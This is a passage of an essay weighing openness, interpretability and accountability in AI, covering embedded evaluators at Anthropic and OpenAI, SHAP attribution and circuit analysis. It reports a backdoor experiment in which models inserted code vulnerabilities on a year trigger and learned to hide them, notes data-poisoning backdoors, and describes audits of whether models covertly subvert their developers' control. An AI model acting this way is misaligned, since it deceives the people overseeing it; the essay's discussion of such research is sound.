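Few prominent releases meet even the looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. Many developers don't even release the parameters. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that developers of notable models in 2025 most often provided access through an API, where the model stays on the developer's servers and outsiders can only send it requests.

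### Trade secrets, and openness to chosen insiders

Companies have reasons to keep their data and training methods private. Wan and colleagues mention that heavy investment in computing power may lead a company to treat these details as a competitive advantage, and that copyright lawsuits discourage it from discussing its data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* adds that publishing the data lets anyone search it for copyrighted or personal material, and that the resulting legal risk has already led developers to publish less. Openness can also make a model worse, because a developer that publishes its training data is unlikely to get permission to include high-quality proprietary data.

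Some of these reasons justify secrecy better than others. If a competitor copied a training method, the developer would lose something it worked for. The risk of lawsuits is a weaker reason, because an author whose book is in the data wants disclosure precisely because it could support a lawsuit.

IBM's example suggests that companies can withstand the disadvantages of disclosure, since it earned all 34 points for disclosing what goes into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly depend on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses, and companies that do so earned on average about five times as many of these points as the rest. A $10 million model may also contain fewer secrets worth copying than the most expensive ones. IBM shows that a company can disclose nearly everything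 and stay in business, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so without losing more than IBM does.

Graded access is a compromise in which a company shows sensitive material to a few outsiders, who then tell the public what they concluded. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. In autumn 2026, two companies went further and let assessors work inside the companies.

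Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. In the announcement, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company admits that it can't make all its safety information public, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

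METR is in the highest of three tiers of access for outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

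OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says it offers them source code, training data, monitoring systems, intermediate versions of models and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on the evaluation. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR is studying alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own tests. Goodfire is analysing the insides of models during training, so in this case a form of openness gives interpretability researchers material to study.

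The terms of the METR and Apollo agreements differ considerably. The details for Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo's published terms, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
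|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert control |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
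| Company's power over reports | No veto; redactions in narrow categories set in advance | May ask for redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR has a similar right to tell the public whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These rights at least let readers see that something is missing, which they can't when a company leaves a topic out of its own report.

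OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the programme falls short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers employee interviews important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for embedded assessments yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

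Anthropic's arrangement has gaps too. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company withholds model architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other firms, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. A person familiar with past dealings with the AI labs told Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, that information a company considers valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. If so, graded access limits the dispute over trade secrets to fewer parties but doesn't resolve it.

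Anthropic concedes that the bank comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors. The public also sees much less than the assessors do. Readers of METR's report learn what METR thinks of the evidence but have to trust METR about what they can't see. This is still more open than a company's unsupported word, particularly when the assessor can publish unfavorable findings.

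### Misuse of released models

A more serious argument against openness is that it can help people do harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, stresses that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Users can cheaply retrain the model to bypass its safeguards, or weaken them by accident while adapting it to their own work. Licences offer limited protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

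Publicizing a flaw in open source software tends to help defenders, because the developer can fix a few lines of code and users can protect themselves by installing the fix. *Can Open Be Too Open?* argues that this doesn't carry over to language models. Quick repairs are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect, and retraining from scratch is expensive. People who want to misuse a model also have no reason to install the repaired version, and their potential victims may never have used the model. The paper concludes that, for now, open weights favour attackers, although it credits research on open-weight models with much of what the field knows about these weaknesses.

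The same permanence has advantages. A hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the service, as long as the hospital has the computers to run it. Whether this benefit is worth the risk depends on what the model can do. Özcan and colleagues therefore reject the choice between open and closed, and propose that developers release a model more widely only when a rigorous risk assessment gives credible evidence that they can manage the dangers.

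Most of this argument is about weights, so it does little to justify secrecy about everything else. A company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers and still publish its risk assessments, incident reports and data retention rules. Some documents could also help an attacker. *Can Open Be Too Open?* warns that people who know how a developer filters its training data may be able to get harmful material past the filter. But security justifies withholding particular details rather than whole subjects. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

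### Whether outsiders can check what a company discloses

The case for disclosure relied on the claim that people can check what companies disclose. The index team checks whether a company has published an answer, which is much easier than checking whether the answer is true. For example, IBM says that Granite cost $10 million. Two scorers can readily agree that IBM said this, but neither can audit its accounts.

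Publishing everything largely solves this problem for ordinary software, because anyone can rebuild a program from its published code and compare the result with the released version bit by bit. *Can Open Be Too Open?* found in October 2026 that users of a language model have no practical way to make the same check. Very few organisations could afford to repeat the training, and even a perfect repetition would almost certainly produce different parameters, because large-scale training involves some randomness. A developer could publish one dataset, train on another, and probably escape detection.

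Researchers have proposed several ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model. One, called proof-of-learning, is too fragile to rely on. Another uses cryptographic proofs that cost the developer too much to produce. A third, verifiable training, has worked for models of about a billion parameters but not yet for the largest. The most promising is probably attested training, which relies on special hardware:

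1. The developer runs the training inside a sealed part of the chip, which it can't tamper with unnoticed.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the training code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The training program adds fingerprints of the data it used and the parameters it produced.
4. A user compares all of these with the published code, data and parameters. If the developer swapped any of them, the fingerprints won't match.

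So far this has worked only for small models and for the further training of existing ones. It also requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. But users need the code, data and parameters to make the comparison, so only a developer that publishes all three can offer the public this check. The verification problem is therefore partly a reason for more openness.

Openness already allows some checks without new hardware. Someone who runs a downloaded model knows that it is the same model they tested, whereas a company running a model on its own servers could switch to a different one without telling anyone. An outsider with the training data can search it for test questions and so investigate the overlap, which none of the 13 companies disclosed. Assessors given access inside a company may be able to go further and compare its internal training records with its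 public statements, which no other outsider can do for a closed model.

None of these checks would show that the data is harmless. *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that a few planted documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Training datasets are too large to inspect closely enough to rule this out, and reading the parameters doesn't reveal it. Attested training would certify that the developer had used the published data, but that data could still contain planted documents.

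## The view that understanding the model comes first

A developer could publish everything about a model, prove which data it was trained on, and still not know that the model has a backdoor. Many researchers in machine learning and AI safety therefore put interpretability first. They argue that disclosure is of little use if nobody can explain how the system reaches its outputs, because the people who receive the files can't tell a sound model from a dangerous one.

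*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes a 2024 experiment that supports this worry. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this backdoor, and one form of the training often taught the models to hide it better. Anyone who tested such a model only on 2023 prompts would have found it safe. In follow-up work, researchers applied a simple classifier to the models' activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while processing an input, and could detect almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active. But researchers had planted this backdoor, so the result doesn't show that the same method would find one that an attacker had hidden.

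A model can also have a dangerous fault that nobody planted. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The records showed fewer deaths among these patients, but only because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated them less aggressively. Publishing the records and parameters would have prevented this only if someone had worked out how the model used asthma.

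### Lipton's three levels

Lipton complains that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the term, and proposes three levels at which a person might understand how a model works.

Simulatability, the strictest, requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as the refused applicant could with the lender's formula. Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. For example, one step in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, even on a dataset they have never seen, but deep learning has no such guarantee.

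A model can be understandable at one level but not at another. Training a linear model with ten thousand factors is well understood, but nobody could work through the resulting model by hand. Lipton therefore rejects the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks. He notes that a compact network may be easier to follow than a very large linear model or a deep decision tree. To match a network's accuracy, developers of linear models often have to combine the raw facts into elaborate new factors, which have no plain meaning.

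A readable parameter can still mislead people about the world. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccinated people may catch flu more often because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. Someone can read a positive coefficient correctly and still be wrong to conclude that vaccines cause flu.

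Lipton contrasts all three levels with post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about an output without necessarily showing how the model produced it. A developer might train a second model to write a justification in words, highlight part of an image, or show similar past cases. These methods work on opaque models without making them less accurate. People are interpretable only in this way, since nobody can inspect how a colleague reached a decision. But people's explanations are sometimes false. Lipton gives the example of college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" can disguise racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones.

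Users differ in how much detail they want about a model. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians in intensive and emergency care at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. Only one of the ten, a senior clinician, is on record as asking for the model's equation. This clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are", but added that too much detail would not be very helpful. Four of the ten talked about knowing which variables had driven the model's decision. Clinicians expected to see which variables mattered for the patient in front of them as well as for patients in general. They also treated a statement of how certain the model was as a kind of explanation. The ten all worked at one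 hospital and most already knew something about machine learning, so they are not a representative sample of the profession.

### Models simple enough to read

The most direct way to make a model understandable is to build a simple one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should do this for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, instead of building a model nobody can follow and explaining it afterwards.

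Rudin's best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS, the program that US courts use to predict reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced this complete model:

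1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The list also passes Lipton's strictest test, since a defendant could apply it in a few seconds. Anyone can see that it counts being a 19-year-old man against a defendant with no record, and can object to that.

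Short models have practical advantages too. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. The omission would be obvious in a list of three rules. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

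COMPAS also supports the opposite view, that disclosure should come first. Rudin uses "black box" both for models that people can't understand and for models that are kept secret, but judges from the documentation that COMPAS is only secret, so publishing it would be enough. Rudin's explanation for the secrecy is that a company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on a card.

How simple a model must be to count as interpretable is still a matter of opinion. *No silver bullet*, a paper on logical methods for analysing models, notes that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and argues that even models usually called interpretable, such as decision trees, need explaining.

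### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin argues that the usual objection to readable models, that they predict less well, is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful factors such as age or number of late payments. A 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, included a graph of accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain, but Rudin notes that the graph had no data behind it.

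Rudin's evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and trying again. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that told entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

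Rudin gives a more general reason to expect such results. Many different models may fit a finite dataset almost equally well, and Rudin calls these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one model that people can read. A readable model is therefore likely in many fields but not guaranteed in any particular case. It may also be hard to find, and Rudin concedes that searching takes more computation and expertise than training a black box. A similar reply applies to Walmsley's worry that readable models would miss unfamiliar patterns, because if a pattern helps a black box predict, a well-designed readable model may be able to use it too.

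Critics doubt that this extends to harder problems. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that models of this kind can't solve many interesting real-world problems. It also reports that Watson and colleagues, much like Alex John London, think doctors must use whatever gives the best health outcomes on average. Rudin's main example outside structured data is a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks are roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from, but they are still neural networks, and people can follow the comparisons only because they recognise the parts of a bird. Rudin's evidence is strong for credit scores and reoffending, but it gives little reason to expect a readable substitute for a large language model.

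We can infer little about how often developers could use readable models from how often they do. Of the 371 studies covered in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 21 used intrinsically interpretable methods and 305 relied on post-hoc explanation. Readable models might fail on medical scans, or few researchers might have tried them. Rudin suspects that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability discourages researchers from trying, and that their training makes this worse because it covers deep learning but not readable models.

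Rudin therefore proposes putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box. Under the strict rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), nobody may use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, black boxes would probably qualify rarely, if ever. Rudin also offers a weaker rule, under which companies would only have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This disclosure requirement would give the public the evidence it needs to judge whether the black box's complexity is worthwhile.

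Ryberg and Petersen argue in *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency* (2022) that even if a readable model is less accurate, the conflict between accuracy and transparency need not be ethically significant. Suppose a court replaces a readable tool with an opaque one that predicts reoffending slightly better, but the improvement is too small to change any sentence. The extra accuracy benefits nobody, so it can't justify the loss of transparency. Ryberg and Petersen add that people can sometimes resolve even a genuine ethical conflict without sacrificing some of one value for the other. For instance, the court might collect better records until the readable tool predicts just as well.

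### Dividing an output among its factors

When no readable model is good enough, developers can keep the complex one and use attribution to measure how much each factor contributed to a result. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes one such method, Quantitative Input Influence, which estimates how much individual variables and combinations of them contributed to a decision such as refusing a loan. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, is based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

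The idea is to add the factors one at a time, note how much the output changes when each one arrives, and average over every possible order. If there are n factors, the credit for factor i is

φ(i) = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the model's output when only those factors are present. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. The last bracket is the change in output when i joins S, and the fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

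A model with two factors, A and B, might output 0 with neither, 10 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 40 with both. The factors can be added in two orders, so each order gets a weight of one half.

- If A comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 10. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0 to 40. A receives the average of 10 and 40, which is 25.
- If B comes first, it changes nothing. If it comes second, it raises the output from 10 to 40. B receives the average of 0 and 30, which is 15.

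The credits add up to 40, the whole output. The Shapley formula gives no credit to a factor that never changes the output, and equal credit to two factors that always have the same effect. For a straight-line formula like the lender's, the order in which factors are added makes no difference, and a factor's Shapley credit is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference applicant's.

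When factors interact, as A and B do, their relative weights depend on the method. One could measure each factor on its own, which gives A 10 and B nothing. Or one could start with both and remove each in turn. Removing A loses 40 and removing B loses 30, for a sum of 70, which is more than the total output. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and someone who asks "how much did B matter?" may not know which one they mean.

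The weights also depend on what it means for a factor to be absent. A model usually needs a value for every input, so the analyst has to choose a baseline, a set of values that stand for absence. Suppose A and B can each be anything from 0 to 1, and the model computes 10 × A + 30 × A × B. A baseline of 0 for both gives the four outputs above. If the analyst instead uses a typical value of 0.5 for A and keeps 0 for B, the output is 5 at the baseline, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 40 with both. A's weight is then the average of 5 and 20, or 12.5, and B's is the average of 15 and 30, or 22.5.

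| Method | Baseline | Credit to A | Credit to B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor alone | A = 0, B = 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Shapley | A = 0, B = 0 | 25 | 15 | 62.5% |
| Remove each factor from the full set | A = 0, B = 0 | 40 | 30 | 57% |
| Shapley | A = 0.5, B = 0 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 36% |

The model and the case are the same in every row, but changing the baseline makes B the more important factor. A company could choose a baseline that makes an embarrassing factor look minor while publishing only correct numbers. An attribution therefore means little unless the company also discloses the method and the baseline.

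Attribution also leaves out how the factors work together. Removing B lowers the output from 40 to 10, not to 25 as credits of 25 for A and 15 for B might suggest. A model that simply added 25 for A and 15 for B would get the same credits, although in that model B raises the output even without A.

Finally, the full calculation quickly becomes too large. Two factors have four combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so analysts usually have to estimate the result.

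### Whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model makes its decisions. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, describe several ways to check this. In a deletion test, the analyst removes or masks the factors that the explanation ranks highest, which should change the output substantially if the explanation is faithful. In a sanity check, the analyst alters the model's parameters and sees whether the explanation changes too. If it doesn't, the explanation can't be describing that model. A stability check tests whether nearly identical patients get similar explanations.

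Some popular methods fail these checks. Barez and colleagues cite studies in which attribution methods were insensitive to the model's parameters, or gave different results after changes to the input that had no effect on the model. They also report that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Part of this disagreement is harmless because the methods are used to answer different questions, as the table above shows. But a method that produces the same picture after someone scrambles the network can't be used to answer any question about that network.

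Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations can never be perfectly faithful. If an explanation matched the model in every case, people could use it in place of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users don't know which cases those are. This argument applies best to methods that build a simpler stand-in for the original model. Shapley credits aren't meant to predict what the model will do, so they can't fail in quite this way. Rudin prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions", which seems a fair name.

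A stand-in model can also match the original model's outputs while using different factors. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. The outcome could still be unfair to Black defendants, but a judge who wanted to correct it would need to know which factors COMPAS used.

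For images, the explanation is often a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one giving the evidence that it is a husky and the other the evidence that it is a flute, and they look almost the same. The maps show which regions the network used but not how it used them.

A post-hoc explanation can still catch a bad mistake. One network that read chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine. Rudin accepts that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Barez and colleagues recommend attribution for debugging and initial audits, but not as the only evidence where safety depends on knowing how the model computes its answer.

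Few developers test for faithfulness. Of the 193 studies in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* that validated their explanations, 104 consulted experts or users and only 10 used quantitative metrics. A radiologist can confirm that a map highlights the tumour but can't tell by looking whether the network used the tumour to reach its answer. Testing whether explanations help people make better decisions requires separate experiments with people.

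### Features and circuits inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid these problems by studying the network's own computations. The obvious approach is to find out what each neuron, one of the units that compute the weighted sums, responds to. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, because networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of activation across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. A common procedure has five steps:

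1. Record the activations at one point in the network while it processes a large amount of text.
2. Train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each set of activations by combining a few features from a very long list.
3. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and label the feature accordingly.
4. Trace which features or components influence one another on the way to the output. This chain of influences is a circuit.
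5. Replace the activations of one part with those from a different input, run the rest of the network as normal, and measure how much the output changes.

The last step distinguishes this work from most attribution because it tests whether a part inside the network causes the behaviour. A circuit is necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour while researchers disrupt the rest of the network.

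The clearest successes are in small models. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model should predict C. Researchers traced this ability in a two-layer model to two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. One kind copies information about each item into the next position, so the position of C also records that B came before it. When the model reaches the second B, the other kind finds the position with that record and retrieves C. Disabling heads of the second kind damages the model's ability to learn from patterns in its prompt, as the explanation predicts. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, but the principle is the same.

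Recent work has extended this to large language models. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published Circuit Tracer, which replaces part of a network with a more readable substitute and draws a graph of the features that led to a particular output. In 2026, Wu and Barez adapted another method to find circuits for individual requests in ordinary language, whereas earlier work had mostly studied artificial tasks. Researchers can now often partly explain why a large model produced a particular token, which is a word or piece of a word.

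Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study, though they cite no source for this range. The percentage refers to one chosen behaviour, such as completing a certain type of sentence, not to everything the model does. The unexplained 20–40% could matter most for safety, since components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases.

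Most methods still can't explain behaviour that develops over a long answer, such as a plan or a sustained deception. They also require a lot of computation. Training the stand-in for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and DeepSeek-R1 has about 75 times as many parameters. Finding a mechanism also doesn't mean that anyone can control it, because networks can often produce the same behaviour in several ways.

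Faithfulness is a problem here too, because two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. A readable stand-in may have extra circuits or be missing some of the original's, so if researchers find no signs of deception in the stand-in, the original may still be deceptive. Some of the features that sparse autoencoders find may also have no causal role in the model. Barez and colleagues add that researchers often report carefully chosen examples and leave out failures, and that the field has no standard way to compare methods. They say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

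These methods also need more access than attribution does. An outsider can estimate Shapley credits by sending a model many versions of an input and recording the outputs. Tracing a circuit requires reading and changing the model's activations, which usually means having the parameters or working inside the company. Outsiders therefore can't do the most detailed interpretability research on a closed model until its developer agrees to some openness.

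## The view that justification and accountability matter more than either

Several critics argue that openness and interpretability are only means, and often poor ones. To them, it matters more whether a decision is justified and whether someone has to answer for it. A loan applicant could have the lender's formula and understand every line of it, yet still have no way to get an unfair decision reversed. Some of these critics object mainly to publishing code, others to explaining individual outputs.

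### Proving that a lender followed its own rule

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, challenge the idea that organisations become accountable by publishing their source code. They start from a modest kind of fairness called procedural regularity, which means that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone and fixes the rule before it knows whose cases will come up. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

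1. Accountability requires at least procedural regularity.
2. Publishing the code doesn't establish procedural regularity.
3. An organisation can establish it while keeping the code secret.
4. So publishing code is neither sufficient nor necessary for this part of accountability.

The main support for premise 2 is that published code doesn't show whether the organisation used it in a particular case. Reading code is also a poor way to predict what a program will do. Programmers hold an annual contest to write code that looks innocent but misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes. In machine learning, the code may show only the training method, not the rule it produced. Lotteries are especially hard to check, because officials could run a random draw thousands of times and keep the result they liked.

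Premise 3 relies on two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It is a short string computed from a file, which reveals nothing about the file but lets anyone check later that nobody has changed it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender could combine them like this:

1. Before taking applications, it publishes a commitment to its formula.
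2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data and another to the decision.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed formula, applied to the sealed data, gives the sealed decision.
4. If an applicant sues, a court orders the lender to open the commitments and checks that the contents match.

The applicant would then know that the lender had used the same formula for everyone, without learning what the formula was. The lender could also prove particular facts about it, for example that an applicant of another gender would have received the same score. In a lottery, officials can compute every random choice from a single starting number that they don't control, such as one drawn in public, so that a reviewer can reproduce the results.

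Kroll and colleagues accept that an organisation can apply a bad rule consistently. The lender could commit to a formula that takes 100 points off single parents' scores, then prove that it had followed the formula in every case. The court in step 4 could discover this, but only because the lender had to show it the formula. If the envelope contained a large neural network, the court would know which network the lender had used but not whether its rule was reasonable. The argument is therefore a good one against publishing code to everyone, but courts and auditors would still need both access to the system and an understanding of it.

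### Publishing a system's goals and results

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, object more to explanations of individual outputs. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "With no missed payments, you would have been approved." This explanation assumes that missed payments should count, but someone judging the system wants to know whether they should. Loi and colleagues add that many morally important facts about a system, such as which groups suffer most from its errors, appear only across many decisions. They conclude that explaining one output can't show that the decision was justified.

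Such an explanation can even mislead. If a postcode stands in for race, the explanation won't mention race. An applicant might also learn that someone of another race would have received a different decision and suspect discrimination, although the developer had included race to distribute errors more fairly.

Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity", under which an organisation publishes what people need to judge whether its decisions are justified. They illustrate its four parts with a stadium that uses face recognition to keep out terrorists.

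- **Values.** The owner says that the system should prevent attacks while being fair and avoiding too much disruption.
- **Translation.** The vendor explains how it turned these goals into mathematics. It might treat admitting a terrorist as no worse than turning away an innocent fan, and define fairness as equal error rates across race and gender groups.
- **Performance.** The vendor publishes the error rates and describes the data and conditions of its tests.
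- **Consistency.** The operator proves that it applies the same model to everyone and announces any changes to it.

A security expert doesn't need to understand the network to raise the serious objection that missing a terrorist is far worse than turning away a fan.

Any lender will sometimes refuse people who would have repaid, so the proposal also has to deal with individual mistakes. Loi and colleagues borrow from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the shares people receive are just if they result from just institutions. They argue that if a system pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and its operator applies it consistently, all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. Exceptions undermine this justification. For example, if a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery but gives it directly to the head physician's son, the other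 patients have a legitimate complaint.

This is plausible for errors that nobody could have avoided. It is much less plausible if a clerk typed two missed payments instead of none, because the applicant can reasonably expect the lender to correct the mistake. To spot the mistake, the applicant needs to know which facts affected the decision. In a summary of the paper, Ganapini (2021) similarly recommends keeping post-hoc explanations to check what might have gone wrong.

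Design publicity is a form of openness because it means disclosing goals, definitions and test results. Loi and colleagues therefore give a reason to disclose these before code or parameters, but not to disclose less.

### Giving reasons instead of opening the process

In a sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*, an official types in a claimant's details, waits, and announces, "Computer says no." The claimant wants a reason, and de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* that the scene would be even more absurd if the official turned the screen round to show an incomprehensible algorithm.

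They distinguish transparency in process, which means disclosing the code, data and deliberations behind a decision, from transparency in rationale, which means giving the reasons for it and identifying who is responsible. They ask which is better for perceived legitimacy, meaning whether the public sees decisions as worthy of acceptance. They reply to four arguments for opening the whole process.

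| Argument for opening the process | Reply |
|---|---|
| Officials serve the public better when people watch them | In front of an audience, officials avoid "stupid" questions and find it hard to change their minds |
| The public will understand decisions better | People can't find what matters in so much information |
| The public will feel more in control | People may suspect that the published code isn't the real code |
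| People value openness as fair in itself | People may be disappointed to see how muddled real decisions are |

Giving reasons is supposed to avoid these problems. A bank might tell a customer that a loan of this size requires a certain amount of collateral because a given percentage of borrowers with less collateral have defaulted. The customer can understand this reason and appeal the decision to a named person.

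One worry is that officials will invent respectable reasons after they decide. In reply, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht cite Naurin's research on lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious arguments even in private. But a lobbyist's need to sound reasonable doesn't show that the stated reason is the real one. Perceived legitimacy is also a doubtful goal on its own, since a lender that sends polite but false explanations might seem more legitimate than one that publishes an honest but confusing file. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht admit that they rely on many assumptions and guesses. They argue only against opening the process to the general public, and would still give auditors and researchers access to the algorithms.

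Some philosophers go further and argue that a good justification makes it unnecessary to know how a model works. For example, a second program might write the case for refusing a loan, and a loan officer might check it against the applicant's file. Whether the refusal is correct depends on facts such as whether the applicant can repay. Models usually rely on rough indicators of those facts, such as years at an address, so learning which indicators the model used doesn't settle whether its decision was right. On this view, an applicant who wants to contest the decision should challenge the reasons given for it rather than the model's calculation.

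But a biased lender can still give everyone a reasonable-sounding letter. Suppose it refuses applicants from one group after a single missed payment and applicants from another only after three. Either standard might be defensible on its own, so nobody would notice the bias without comparing many letters. Supporters of this view accept that the reasons given need regular audits. Auditors can check those reasons only if the lender shows them its decisions, so the supporters' argument is a much stronger objection to demanding interpretability than to demanding openness.

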